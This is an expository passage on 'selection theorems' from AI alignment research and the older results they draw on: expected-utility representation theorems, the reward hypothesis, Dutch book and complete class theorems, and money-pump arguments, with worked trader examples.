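# Selection Theorems and Their Precedents in Decision Theory, Economics and Cybernetics

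## The selection theorem program and the older results it claims

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of agent that a selection process tends to produce. For example, natural selection may produce a bacterium, market competition a trading firm, and machine-learning training a neural network. The term dates from September 2021 and belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Most of the theorems now called selection theorems are much older. Decision theorists, statisticians, economists and cyberneticians (students of control in machines and animals) proved them for other purposes.

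Alignment researchers have since restated some of these theorems, repaired others and extended a few, often in posts on internet forums. Whether specialists in the original field would consider this work an advance is a separate question for each theorem.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed the program on the forum LessWrong. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) defines a selection theorem, roughly, as a result about which "agent type signatures" a process will select for in some broad class of environments. Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, modeling its surroundings and making decisions, but their working models of it are systems of equations that contain no goals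 or beliefs. He wanted mathematics that would derive the goals from the equations.

In this literature, an agent is a system that takes in observations and produces actions, and its policy is the rule that connects them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as just a policy, which maps the history so far and a goal to the next action. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Researchers sometimes mean the utility function as a part of the agent and sometimes only as an observer's summary of the agent's choices, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

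### Type signatures

In programming, a type signature gives the kinds of data that a function accepts and returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" are different functions with the same signature, since both turn one real number into another. The example comes from *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction for newcomers. For agents, Wentworth breaks the idea into three questions:

- **Representation:** what are the agent's high-level parts, such as goals and a world model, and what mathematical object can stand for each?
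- **Interfaces:** what passes between those parts, and between them and the environment?
- **Embedding:** how do the abstract parts relate to the physical system that carries them?

The same introduction illustrates this with floor-mopping robots. One robot wants the floor polished until the polish is on, then wants it off, so it applies and removes polish forever. Its goal is not represented as a consistent ranking of rooms. The same robot also has an embedding fault, because its model of the world is only a model of its camera image. When a photograph of a different room is held up to the camera, the robot behaves as if it had moved there. Another robot makes sensible decisions but has an interface problem, because it outputs English sentences when its motors need commands. It stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop".

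A selection theorem usually assumes some of the type signature and derives the rest. For example, the coherence theorems are the results behind the claim that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. In Wentworth's reading, they give a representation consisting of a utility function and a probability distribution. They partly assume the interfaces, since both functions apply to the outcomes of bets and the environment fixes those bets in advance. For the embedding, the agent interacts with the world only through the bets, and the utilities and probabilities relate to its machinery only in that it behaves as if it had them.

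Wentworth thinks this fits real agents badly. In a follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he complains that economists and AI researchers cite coherence theorems and then define utility over complete states or histories of the world, which the agent cannot bet on. He thinks human goals seem to concern things that people infer but never observe directly, and nobody can settle a bet on those.

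### The results on the list

Wentworth counted the following as existing selection theorems.

| Result | What it is said to show |
|---|---|
| Coherence theorems (Dutch book theorems, the complete class theorem, Savage's theorem, the fundamental theorem of asset pricing) | A strategy that no other strategy dominates is equivalent to maximizing expected utility |
| Kelly criterion | Among bettors who stake their wealth again and again, those who maximize its expected logarithm grow fastest in the long run |
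| Good regulator theorem | Whatever regulates a system well must be a model of that system |
| "Gooder regulator" theorem, Wentworth's own repair | The best compressed memory for a regulator with varied tasks is equivalent to the posterior over the system's states |
| Subagents argument | An agent with internal state can avoid dominated strategies while acting like a committee with several utility functions |
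| Utility maximization as compression | Maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the length of a description of the world under some fixed code |

He rated the compression result a very weak example. The label is easily extended to other results. In a comment on the original post, Linda Linsefors offered a result, joint with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell, about simple learning algorithms in settings where the outcome depends on both the learner's action and the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Wentworth accepted it as "definitely a selection theorem".

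The classical papers mostly give no account of selection. Wentworth concedes that a theorem on his list "need not directly talk about selection" and may only describe what optimal strategies have in common. The Kelly criterion is the clearest exception, because relative growth of wealth is itself a kind of selection. For the coherence theorems and the subagents argument, he adds a step to connect them to selection. If every strategy outside a certain class is dominated, and if the selection process has a rich enough set of strategies to draw on and can find the better ones, then the better ones should displace the rest, all else equal. In the AXRP interview, he called "selection theorems" a bad name and described this step as the implicit claim behind the coherence theorems.

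The optimal strategy may not be the one that is selected. Evolution proceeds by mutation, and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, by small adjustments to the network's parameters. Wentworth notes that neither process will reach a design, however good, if everything close to it is bad. He therefore expected the most important future theorems to concern optima that are broad (small changes to the design do little harm) and robust (small changes to the environment do little harm). For the optimal strategy to be selected, the process must also reward what the theorem counts as a gain, since a strategy that dominates in money may not dominate in offspring.

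### Four claims about one trader

People who argue from these theorems tend to conflate four claims. One example, a trader who deals in gold, oil and wheat, is enough to distinguish them.

The weakest claim is that an observer can describe the trader's choices as maximizing something. Without further restriction, this is true of any trader, and even of a rock, because a utility function that gives 1 to whatever something actually does and 0 to everything else fits any behavior. Wentworth saw this problem, and wrote under his follow-up post that he wanted to know in what sense *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximizer and a rock does not. Representation theorems give the claim some content by restricting the form of the description. If the trader's preferences obey certain axioms, one fixed set of utilities accounts for all her choices among gambles.

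A claim of sure loss concerns traders whom no such description fits. Suppose a trader will pay a dollar to swap gold for oil, a dollar to swap oil for wheat, and a dollar to swap wheat for gold. After three trades she has her gold back and is three dollars poorer. A representation theorem does not imply this loss, because it covers only traders who obey the axioms. To derive the loss, one must also assume that somebody offers her the trades, that she accepts each one without looking ahead to the next, and that she cares about the dollars. One must also show that every violation of the axioms, not only this circular one, makes a loss possible.

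The next claim is about survival: that she outlives her rivals. Suppose she now has perfectly consistent preferences, with utility equal to wealth, and is offered a series of even-money bets that she wins 60 percent of the time. To maximize expected wealth, she stakes everything in every round. Nobody can run a money pump on her, and after ten rounds her expected wealth is about six times what she started with. But her chance of having any money at all is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. A rival who stakes a fifth of current wealth each time, as the Kelly criterion prescribes, will very probably outlast her. Meanwhile, a trader with circular preferences may do well for years if nobody notices the circle. Survival depends on which bets come up, how gains compound and who the rivals are, and consistent preferences don't determine any of these.

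The last claim, about structure, is that she contains certain parts, such as a store of probabilities and a procedure that searches for the best trade. But two trading programs could place identical orders even if one computes probabilities and searches, while the other looks up each situation in an enormous table of orders that somebody copied from the first program's records. They would earn the same money and survive equally long, so no theorem about behavior or survival alone can distinguish them. That would require a premise about something else, such as limits on memory or computing time, or how the program came about.

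In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth set out what he would accept as a solution to the structural question, for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 bounty. A solution would assume that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. It would then show that the system very probably has an internal world model and a search process, each exchanging information with the rest only through a narrow channel. Wentworth wrote that coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem, two of the main entries in his own list, get "zero credit" here because they establish only equivalence of behavior.

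In the comments, Alex Flint gave a reason to think the structural claim is hard. His planner starts with an arbitrary plan, then repeatedly draws a batch of candidate world models, scores each one for how well it models the world, and nudges the plan for each model in proportion to its score. In the long run it should reach the same plan as a machine that first forms its beliefs and then plans with them, but its memory never holds a model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint's planner generally needs more computation, and he suggested that the interesting theorem would be that the most efficient version must keep modeling and planning separate. A later group project, written up in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, ended without a theorem.

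Recent academic papers differ in the same way. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that every good regulator "can be interpreted as having a model", which is a claim about how regulators can be described. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi takes up Wentworth's idea of a selection argument and objects that classical results in control show only that an optimal controller can be built from a world model. Nayebi sets out to prove that good performance requires a world model.

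### What the program is for

Wentworth expected most of the core ideas to merge eventually into a small number of "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps only one, and thought that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment. Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked how they would do so. Wentworth's main answer was that they could help with understanding human values. Inferring what people want from what they do requires assumptions about how wants and actions connect, and he thought the standard assumption, that people have utility functions, was false. Because evolution selected humans, theorems about what evolution selects for could supply better assumptions. He also hoped researchers could learn from the theorems what to look for inside a trained network that might have acquired goals of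 its own.

Shah supported the program with reservations. He had earlier argued that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior, and he repeated that they need a further assumption, such as that there is some resource, like money, that the agent does not value for its own sake. He found it plausible that the program would give a better picture of agency. He was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI, but thought the program would be more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed. In his replies, Wentworth conceded that the existing coherence theorems have "major problems in their implicit assumptions", which he considered the main reason they fail for humans.

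The program has since slowed somewhat. Kwa returned to the post about two years later and still thought it valuable, but had seen little research on selection theorems in the meantime. Wentworth's yearly statement, *The Plan − 2025 Update*, emphasizes natural abstraction, the idea that the physical world favors some ways of summarizing it over others. But the term "selection theorems" has also appeared outside the forum, in the subtitle of Nayebi's paper in the 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

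### Four tests for an advance

*Selection Theorems* suggests that contributors strengthen an existing theorem, unify two of them, apply one to a real system and fix whatever breaks, or find one with a "giant gaping hole" and fill it. Any of these could be an advance, depending partly on what researchers who work on the theorem already know and care about. The four tests below are this report's own.

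1. Is the statement new?
2. Is the proof sound?
3. Are the assumptions weaker, or more realistic, than those of earlier results?
4. Does the result answer a question that the field asks?

It is hard to judge from outside a field whether a result is new. Wentworth once reasoned that since nobody can pump money out of an ideal financial market, the coherence theorems should imply that the market has a utility function, and he went looking for it. He told AXRP that he eventually came across a result already known in economics, the nonexistence of a representative agent, which means that such a market need not have a utility function. This was a useful correction to the coherence theorems for alignment researchers, though it would have taught an economist nothing new about markets.

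Soundness includes how much a proof covers. The subagents argument, for instance, came with a proof for the case without probabilities and a conjecture for the rest. Weaker assumptions are not always more realistic, so a theorem that assumes more than its predecessor can still be better if the extra assumption is true of real agents. Fields are most likely to disagree on the fourth test. Wentworth wants to know what is inside the trader, while an economist who uses a utility function only to summarize the trader's choices doesn't need to know.

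## Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage: utility and probability derived from axioms

An economist who summarizes a trader's choices with a utility function relies on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They stated it in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the proof in the 1947 edition. The theorem covers gambles with known odds, such as roulette. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage treated the more common case in which nobody supplies the odds, and derived both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her choices. Both results are representation theorems, so on their own they support only the weakest of the four claims about the trader, that a certain description fits what she does.

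### Utility from choices between lotteries

A lottery, in this setting, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences between lotteries:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
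- **Independence:** she likes A at least as much as B exactly when she likes a mixture of A and C at least as much as the same mixture of B and C.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

The theorem is that her preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there are utilities for the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of scale and zero point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Anyone whose choices fit no such utilities therefore breaks at least one axiom, and every axiom is necessary for the conclusion.

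The proof calibrates the utility of each outcome against gambles between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are $0, $50 and $100, with u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the trader finds $50 for sure exactly as good as a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is 70 percent, then u($50) = 0.7.

Next, she considers a lottery with an even chance of $50 or nothing. By independence, she is indifferent between this lottery and one that replaces the $50 with a 70 percent chance of $100, which gives her a 35 percent chance of $100 overall. The original lottery's expected utility is also 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in the same way to some chance of $100, and she prefers the bigger chance. The proof is uncontroversial, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked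 version.

The figure of 0.7 combines how much she likes money with how she feels about risk, and the theorem cannot separate the two. It therefore does not mean that $50 would give her 70 percent of the pleasure of $100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, remarking that they had practically defined utility as the quantity one may legitimately average.

### Probability from choices between bets

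Savage began with states, outcomes and acts. A state is one way the world might turn out, an outcome is whatever the agent cares about, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. The agent's preferences are between acts, and no probabilities appear in the axioms.

His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some of the states, those states should make no difference to which act she prefers. This sounds harmless, but many people violate it in an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Somebody will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and there are two choices to make:

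| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, option B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, option B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. But the two choices differ only in the last column, where A and B always match, so the principle requires the same answer both times. Savage himself first gave the popular answers, then decided he had made a mistake.

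We can find the trader's probabilities by comparing bets with the same prize. If she prefers a bet that pays $100 if there is no drought this summer to one that pays $100 if there is, she considers a drought less likely than not. To get a number, we can compare the drought bet with a draw from an urn of ten balls, where she doesn't mind which ball carries the prize. If the drought bet is as good to her as a bet that pays $100 if any of three chosen balls is drawn, her probability of a drought is 0.3. Savage's other axioms ensure, among other things, that the size of the prize does not affect the answer, and that there are enough states to make comparisons as fine as we like.

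These measurements can then be used to predict her other choices. Suppose that buying wheat would bring her $100 in a drought and $50 otherwise, while buying shares in a flour mill would bring nothing in a drought and $100 otherwise. The mill shares have a higher expected payoff, $70 against $65 for the wheat. But the wheat has a higher expected utility, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, against 0.7 for the mill shares. She should therefore buy the wheat, and if she buys the mill shares, she has violated at least one axiom.

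### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage assumed that an agent can compare all acts, meaning all functions from states to outcomes. With two states and three outcomes there are nine acts, and with ten states and five outcomes there are nearly ten million. They include a constant act for each outcome, which produces that outcome in every state.

This is tolerable when the outcomes are sums of money, since a bookmaker could write a contract for any of the nine. It is much stranger for an outcome like "losing the crop to drought", because Savage's agent must have a preference about an act that causes her to lose the crop to drought in a summer without drought. Some decision theorists regard such nonsensical acts as the main problem with his result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

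Charlie Steiner raised a related objection in the comments on Wentworth's *Selection Theorems*. In Savage's framework, if two acts are available, so is the act that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. Steiner said that people don't work like this, and wanted a model of humans to include the complicated, psychological limits on which actions they consider. Wentworth replied that natural selection produced that psychology. A selection theorem should answer questions like what selection produces and what data structure can represent it.

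Steiner still expected researchers to choose a model of human preferences mainly based on what they wanted to do with it. Wentworth thought the system being modeled might not fit the model they chose. For example, if someone's beliefs have two separate peaks, a model that reports a single best estimate will mislead its users.

Wentworth's reply is reasonable as a research proposal, but it does not repair Savage's theorem. Savage takes the set of acts as given, and nobody in the exchange had a theorem about which acts an evolved agent would consider. Such a theorem would probably be new to decision theorists, but they already know the objection and have made some progress on it. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) showed that constant acts for every outcome are unnecessary. Two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally are enough, as long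 as utilities apply only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. But the agent can still mix acts freely across states, so the theory still does not cover the limits Steiner had in mind.

### One set of choices, many possible beliefs

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Textbooks usually say simply that the probabilities are unique, which Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, calls correct but significantly incomplete.

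The trader shows why. Her choices fit a probability of 0.3 for drought, with money worth the same to her in either kind of summer. They fit a probability of 0.5 equally well if all her utilities in a drought are multiplied by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and all her utilities otherwise by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The wheat is still worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.79, the mill is still worth 0.5 × 1.4 × 1 = 0.7, and every other act keeps its old value. No choice between acts could distinguish a trader who thinks drought unlikely from one who thinks it an even chance but cares less than half as much about money in a drought.

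Such people may well exist. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann imagined a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. Whatever he thought of her chances, he might prefer a bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her.

Baccelli points out that one could assign the same probabilities to all of Savage's agents, however differently they behave, and attribute all the differences to their utilities. Even an agent who gives a state zero probability makes the same choices as one who doesn't care what she gets in that state. Stricter axioms would not help, because preferences between acts cannot express the assumption that utility is the same in every state. Within any state that matters to an agent's choices, however, those choices do determine the order of the outcomes and of the differences between their utilities. They therefore reveal most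 of what economists want to know about her desires, but very little about her beliefs.

Another ambiguity arises when an act may affect which state comes about. An employee's effort, for example, changes the chance that the company makes a profit and is also a burden to the employee. Savage's theory assumes that agents do not think they have such influence. But Baccelli shows that agents who do think so can still obey all of Savage's axioms, if their probabilities and utilities both vary with the act in ways that cancel out.

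### Whether the numbers describe anything inside the agent

Probabilities and utilities can be read "as if", as only a compact way to describe choices, or realistically, as the beliefs and desires that cause the choices. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that economists typically hold the "as if" view and philosophers the realist view.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave perhaps the neatest argument for the "as if" reading in 2000. An agent who satisfies the axioms can be redescribed by multiplying each of her probabilities by nine and adding one. The trader's degree of belief in a drought is then 3.7 and her degree of belief in no drought is 7.3, on a scale from 1 to 10. These numbers are not probabilities, because they add up to 11 when certainty is 10. But if her decision rule first subtracts one and divides by nine, she makes the same choices as before.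 So something other than her choices must justify the claim that she really has probabilities and maximizes expected utility.

With state-dependent utility, the rival descriptions disagree about whether she thinks a drought is less likely than not, so they differ by more than a change of units.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make a broader case against using the theorem to infer what someone believes. They note that one can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of his enemy Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

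A realist could answer that real minds are not like this. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, the connection between choices and beliefs would then be an empirical claim, and for people the evidence is poor. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 rather than $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 rather than $2,295 for a computer. Psychologists have found reliable violations of independence and transitivity. Saying that people approximately maximize expected utility doesn't help much, because other theories of the same generality predict their choices better.

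One could also claim only that people would have the beliefs the theorem assigns if they obeyed the axioms, but nobody is known to obey them, so this describes only hypothetical people. Finally, one could define "degree of belief" as whatever the theorem assigns. But then people who break the axioms have no degrees of belief, and those who obey them maximize expected utility by definition, so it is pointless to tell anyone that they ought to. Meacham and Weisberg would leave it to psychologists to find out what degrees of belief are, and whether there are any.

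The realist's best argument is an inference to the best explanation. If one set of probabilities and utilities correctly predicts many varied choices, it would be quite a coincidence if nothing in the agent corresponded to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Savage's theorem does not entail the realist reading, but this kind of inference favors it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare beliefs and preferences to electrons, which scientists also cannot observe directly but postulate because the theories that include them work.

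This is probably the right way to argue for realism, but its strength depends on how well the theory works. On Meacham and Weisberg's evidence, rival theories work better for people. The inference would be stronger for a machine whose choices fit expected utility across many situations, though a table of copied orders would still fit just as well.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the behavioral reading even for those who want psychological explanations of choice. Okasha argues that the realist reading is better for describing agents, but that advice about how to choose requires the "as if" reading. On the "as if" reading, utility merely summarizes preferences, so "maximize expected utility" means "obey the axioms", and one can defend each axiom separately. On the realist reading, utility is a real strength of desire, and the axioms give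 no reason to average it rather than, say, put extra weight on the worst outcomes. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, prefers to argue in the other direction, deriving norms for preference from degrees of belief that have their own justification.

### What counts as progress

Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, argue that economic theory should provide predictions and understanding, and they assess representation theorems by that standard. In practice, decision theorists value weaker axioms, more exact statements of uniqueness, and extensions to new kinds of choice. Gaifman and Liu's result uses weaker axioms, and Baccelli's concerns uniqueness.

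Other work removes or relaxes one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1954 and found that utility becomes a list of numbers compared in order, so the second number matters only if the first ones tie. Aumann dropped completeness in 1962. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) allows small violations of the axioms and proves that the resulting preferences are close to some expected utility preference. This gives "approximately rational" an exact meaning, though whether people's violations are small is an empirical question.

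Recent work extends this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of such a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which preferences would make this true.

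Their agent has preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The four classical axioms give each history a utility, and one could define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, they needed a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that adding a step t to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. If γ(t) is 0.9, the preference weakens by a tenth, whatever the histories are.

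Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h, and the agent prefers higher expected u. They also formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

Much of this was already known. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, derived a reward per step and a multiplier on the future from a "memoryless" axiom, under which a shared first step never changes the preference between what follows. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, their own is equivalent to this one, except that it also prevents the multiplier from exceeding 1. Economists had studied similar conditions on preferences over time since Tjalling Koopmans's work in 1960. Bowling and colleagues add greater generality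 about environments, a single treatment of the several objectives that reinforcement learning researchers use, and an answer to a question those researchers were asking.

The theorem is useful partly for identifying goals that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a delivery company wants to maximize profit while expecting at most one accident a year. Plan A earns $10 million with one expected accident, and plan B earns $20 million with two, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides between the chosen plan and closing down, which earns nothing and causes no accidents. Both plans then meet the limit and B has the higher expected profit, so the company prefers B, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues infer that such constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement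 Learning* (2023) leaves open whether the objectives or the axioms are at fault.

Later papers mostly accept the theorem but question its assumptions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), object that the axioms exclude goals that can't be compared or have no common measure. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), drop continuity, as Hausner did, to allow for an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any added chance of it. The reward then needs two numbers, one for avoiding the catastrophe and one for everything else. The best policies keep many convenient properties that they lose under constraints like the delivery company's. But even a tiny reduction in the risk of catastrophe then outweighs any gain elsewhere.

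*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses a version of Savage's problem of separating beliefs from desires. When someone compares two unfinished courses of events, her answer reflects her beliefs about what will happen next as well as her goals. The paper gives axioms under which one can still recover her preferences between complete futures. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) returns to Wentworth's example of the bacterium. It treats survival and replication as the bacterium's final goal, and finding food or regulating acidity as means to that goal. It argues that the reward hypothesis faces separate difficulties at each level.

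Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences. They also point out that Bowling and colleagues had to choose how to connect preferences between histories with preferences between policies. Bowling and colleagues' rule is that one policy is better than another if, from some time onward, the agent always prefers the histories the first policy produces. Abel and Ho call this rule natural but not the only option, and expect other choices to lead to other theorems.

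## Dutch books, complete classes and money pumps in statistics and economics

Unlike representation theorems, which establish no penalty for violating their axioms, several results in probability theory, statistics, finance and economics show that an inconsistent agent does worse than she could have done, by a standard she herself accepts. These results differ considerably in what they assume about her and in whether someone must be there to profit from her inconsistency.

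### Bets that lose whatever happens

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, tied beliefs to betting prices. An agent whose credence (degree of belief) in rain tomorrow is 0.6 considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, so she will buy or sell the ticket at that price. If her credence in no rain is also 0.6, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain for $1.20 in total. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents.

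The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the Dutch book theorem for the kind of bets de Finetti used. The probability axioms forbid negative credences and require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. If two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their credences. An agent whose credences break any of these rules will accept, at her own prices, a set of bets that guarantees her a loss.

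According to the converse theorem, if an agent obeys the axioms, no finite set of such bets can guarantee her a loss. By her own probabilities, each ticket has an expected profit of zero at her price, so any finite set of tickets does too. If she lost money in every possible state, her expected profit would be negative, so there must be some state in which she doesn't lose.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) points out that a theorem of this kind is only one of three premises in the argument that credences ought to be probabilities. The other two link credences to bets and the loss to irrationality, and both can be disputed. The agent might pay 60 cents for either ticket but refuse the second once she holds the first, or she might not bet at all. The argument also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to her, so it takes her utility function for money as given and derives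 only the probabilities.

The counterpart in finance is the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. An arbitrage is a portfolio that costs nothing, cannot lose and might gain. A market has no arbitrage exactly when one can assign a positive weight to each state so that the price of every asset is the weighted sum of its payoffs. If interest rates are zero, the weights add up to 1, like probabilities.

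The weights need not be anybody's beliefs. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 in a drought costs 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 otherwise costs 60 cents. Everyone in the market may think that a drought has a probability of 0.3 and still pay 40 cents, because a dollar is worth more when the crop has failed. This is the ambiguity Baccelli found in Savage's theorem, with prices in place of preferences. The weights may not be unique either. If the only assets are cash and a share that costs $1 now and will end up worth nothing, $1 or $2, any positive weights will fit as long as the highest and lowest values get the same weight.

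### Wald's theorem: undominated rules and priors

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion in the 1940s without assuming a bookmaker. In his framework, a statistician observes data and then acts, and a decision rule gives the action for each possible observation. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss if that state is true. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

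Suppose the trader owns a wheat field. A drought would cost her $10,000, and full insurance costs $3,000. A forecast is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not a drought is coming. She has four rules to choose from:

| Rule | Risk in a drought | Risk otherwise | Optimal if her prior probability of drought is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never insure | $10,000 | $0 | below about 10% |
| Insure if the forecast is drought | $4,400 | $600 | about 10% to 63% |
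| Always insure | $3,000 | $3,000 | above about 63% |
| Insure if the forecast is no drought | $8,600 | $2,400 | never optimal |

A diagram of the theorem has the risk in a drought on the horizontal axis and the risk otherwise on the vertical axis. Each rule is a point. She can also pick a rule at random, which gives her all the points in between, so her options fill a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners. A point is undominated if no other point of the parallelogram lies directly below it, directly to its left, or both below and to its left. The undominated points make up the lower left boundary, which runs from "never insure" through "insure if the forecast is drought" to "always insure".

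Under a given prior, such as a 30 percent probability of drought, all the points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line that slopes downward. If we slide this line outward from near the origin, it first touches the parallelogram at the rule of following the forecast, where the expected loss is $1,740. Never insuring and always insuring both have an expected loss of $3,000. With another prior the line has a different slope, and it may touch the boundary elsewhere.

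The argument also works in reverse. Because the region is convex, we can draw a downward-sloping line through any point on its lower left boundary, with the whole region on or above the line. The slope of that line gives a prior for which the rule at that point is optimal. This is the complete class theorem for two states, and the proof extends to any finite number of states.

Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states that a rule is undominated if and only if it minimizes expected loss for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. This is true when the region has straight edges, as it does here. If the boundary is curved, a point at its end may need a prior that gives some state zero probability. Versions for infinitely many states exist but are highly technical.

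Wald's theorem assumes a set of possible actions, the probability of each observation in each state, and a loss function. The loss function puts a number on every outcome, so the statistician's preferences between outcomes are complete. Within each state, she also judges a rule by its expected loss, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent judges gambles with known odds by their expected utility. The theorem therefore adds a prior to an agent who already has a utility function, and cannot be a reason for having a utility function. The agent may also act as if she had a prior without using one. For example, a trader who follows the forecast out of habit is undominated, and her habit is consistent with any prior between about 10 and 63 percent.

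Even a statistician who accepts all this may have good reason to use a dominated rule. As Rougier notes, an undominated rule need not dominate any particular bad one. "Always insure" is undominated, for example, but in a year without drought it costs more than the perverse rule at the bottom of the table. The statistician may also know that a better rule exists without knowing which one it is, and the better rule may take more work to compute.

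The best-known example is Stein's paradox. Statisticians often estimate an unknown quantity by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the data most probable. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that, when several averages are estimated together, another rule can have a lower expected squared error whatever the true values are. The result caused consternation, but maximum likelihood is still the most common method in large areas of applied statistics, so dominated rules can evidently stay in use for decades among people who know the theorem.

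### The money pump and the trader who looks ahead

Money pumps exploit inconsistent preferences, just as Dutch books exploit inconsistent beliefs. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money pump to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of how someone could form circular preferences like those of the trader in gold, oil and wheat. A job candidate can choose between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers a higher rank when the difference in pay is small, but prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays so much more. A dean can exploit this by taking a bribe for each swap.

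The simple pump works only on people who don't think ahead. The trader prefers oil to gold, wheat to oil and gold to wheat. Suppose she starts with gold and knows that somebody will offer her the three swaps in turn, charging a dollar for the last only. She can predict that she would pay the dollar to swap wheat for gold. Accepting the second swap would leave her with gold again and a dollar poorer, and she would rather keep the oil. So she takes the first swap, refuses the second and ends up with oil, having paid nothing.

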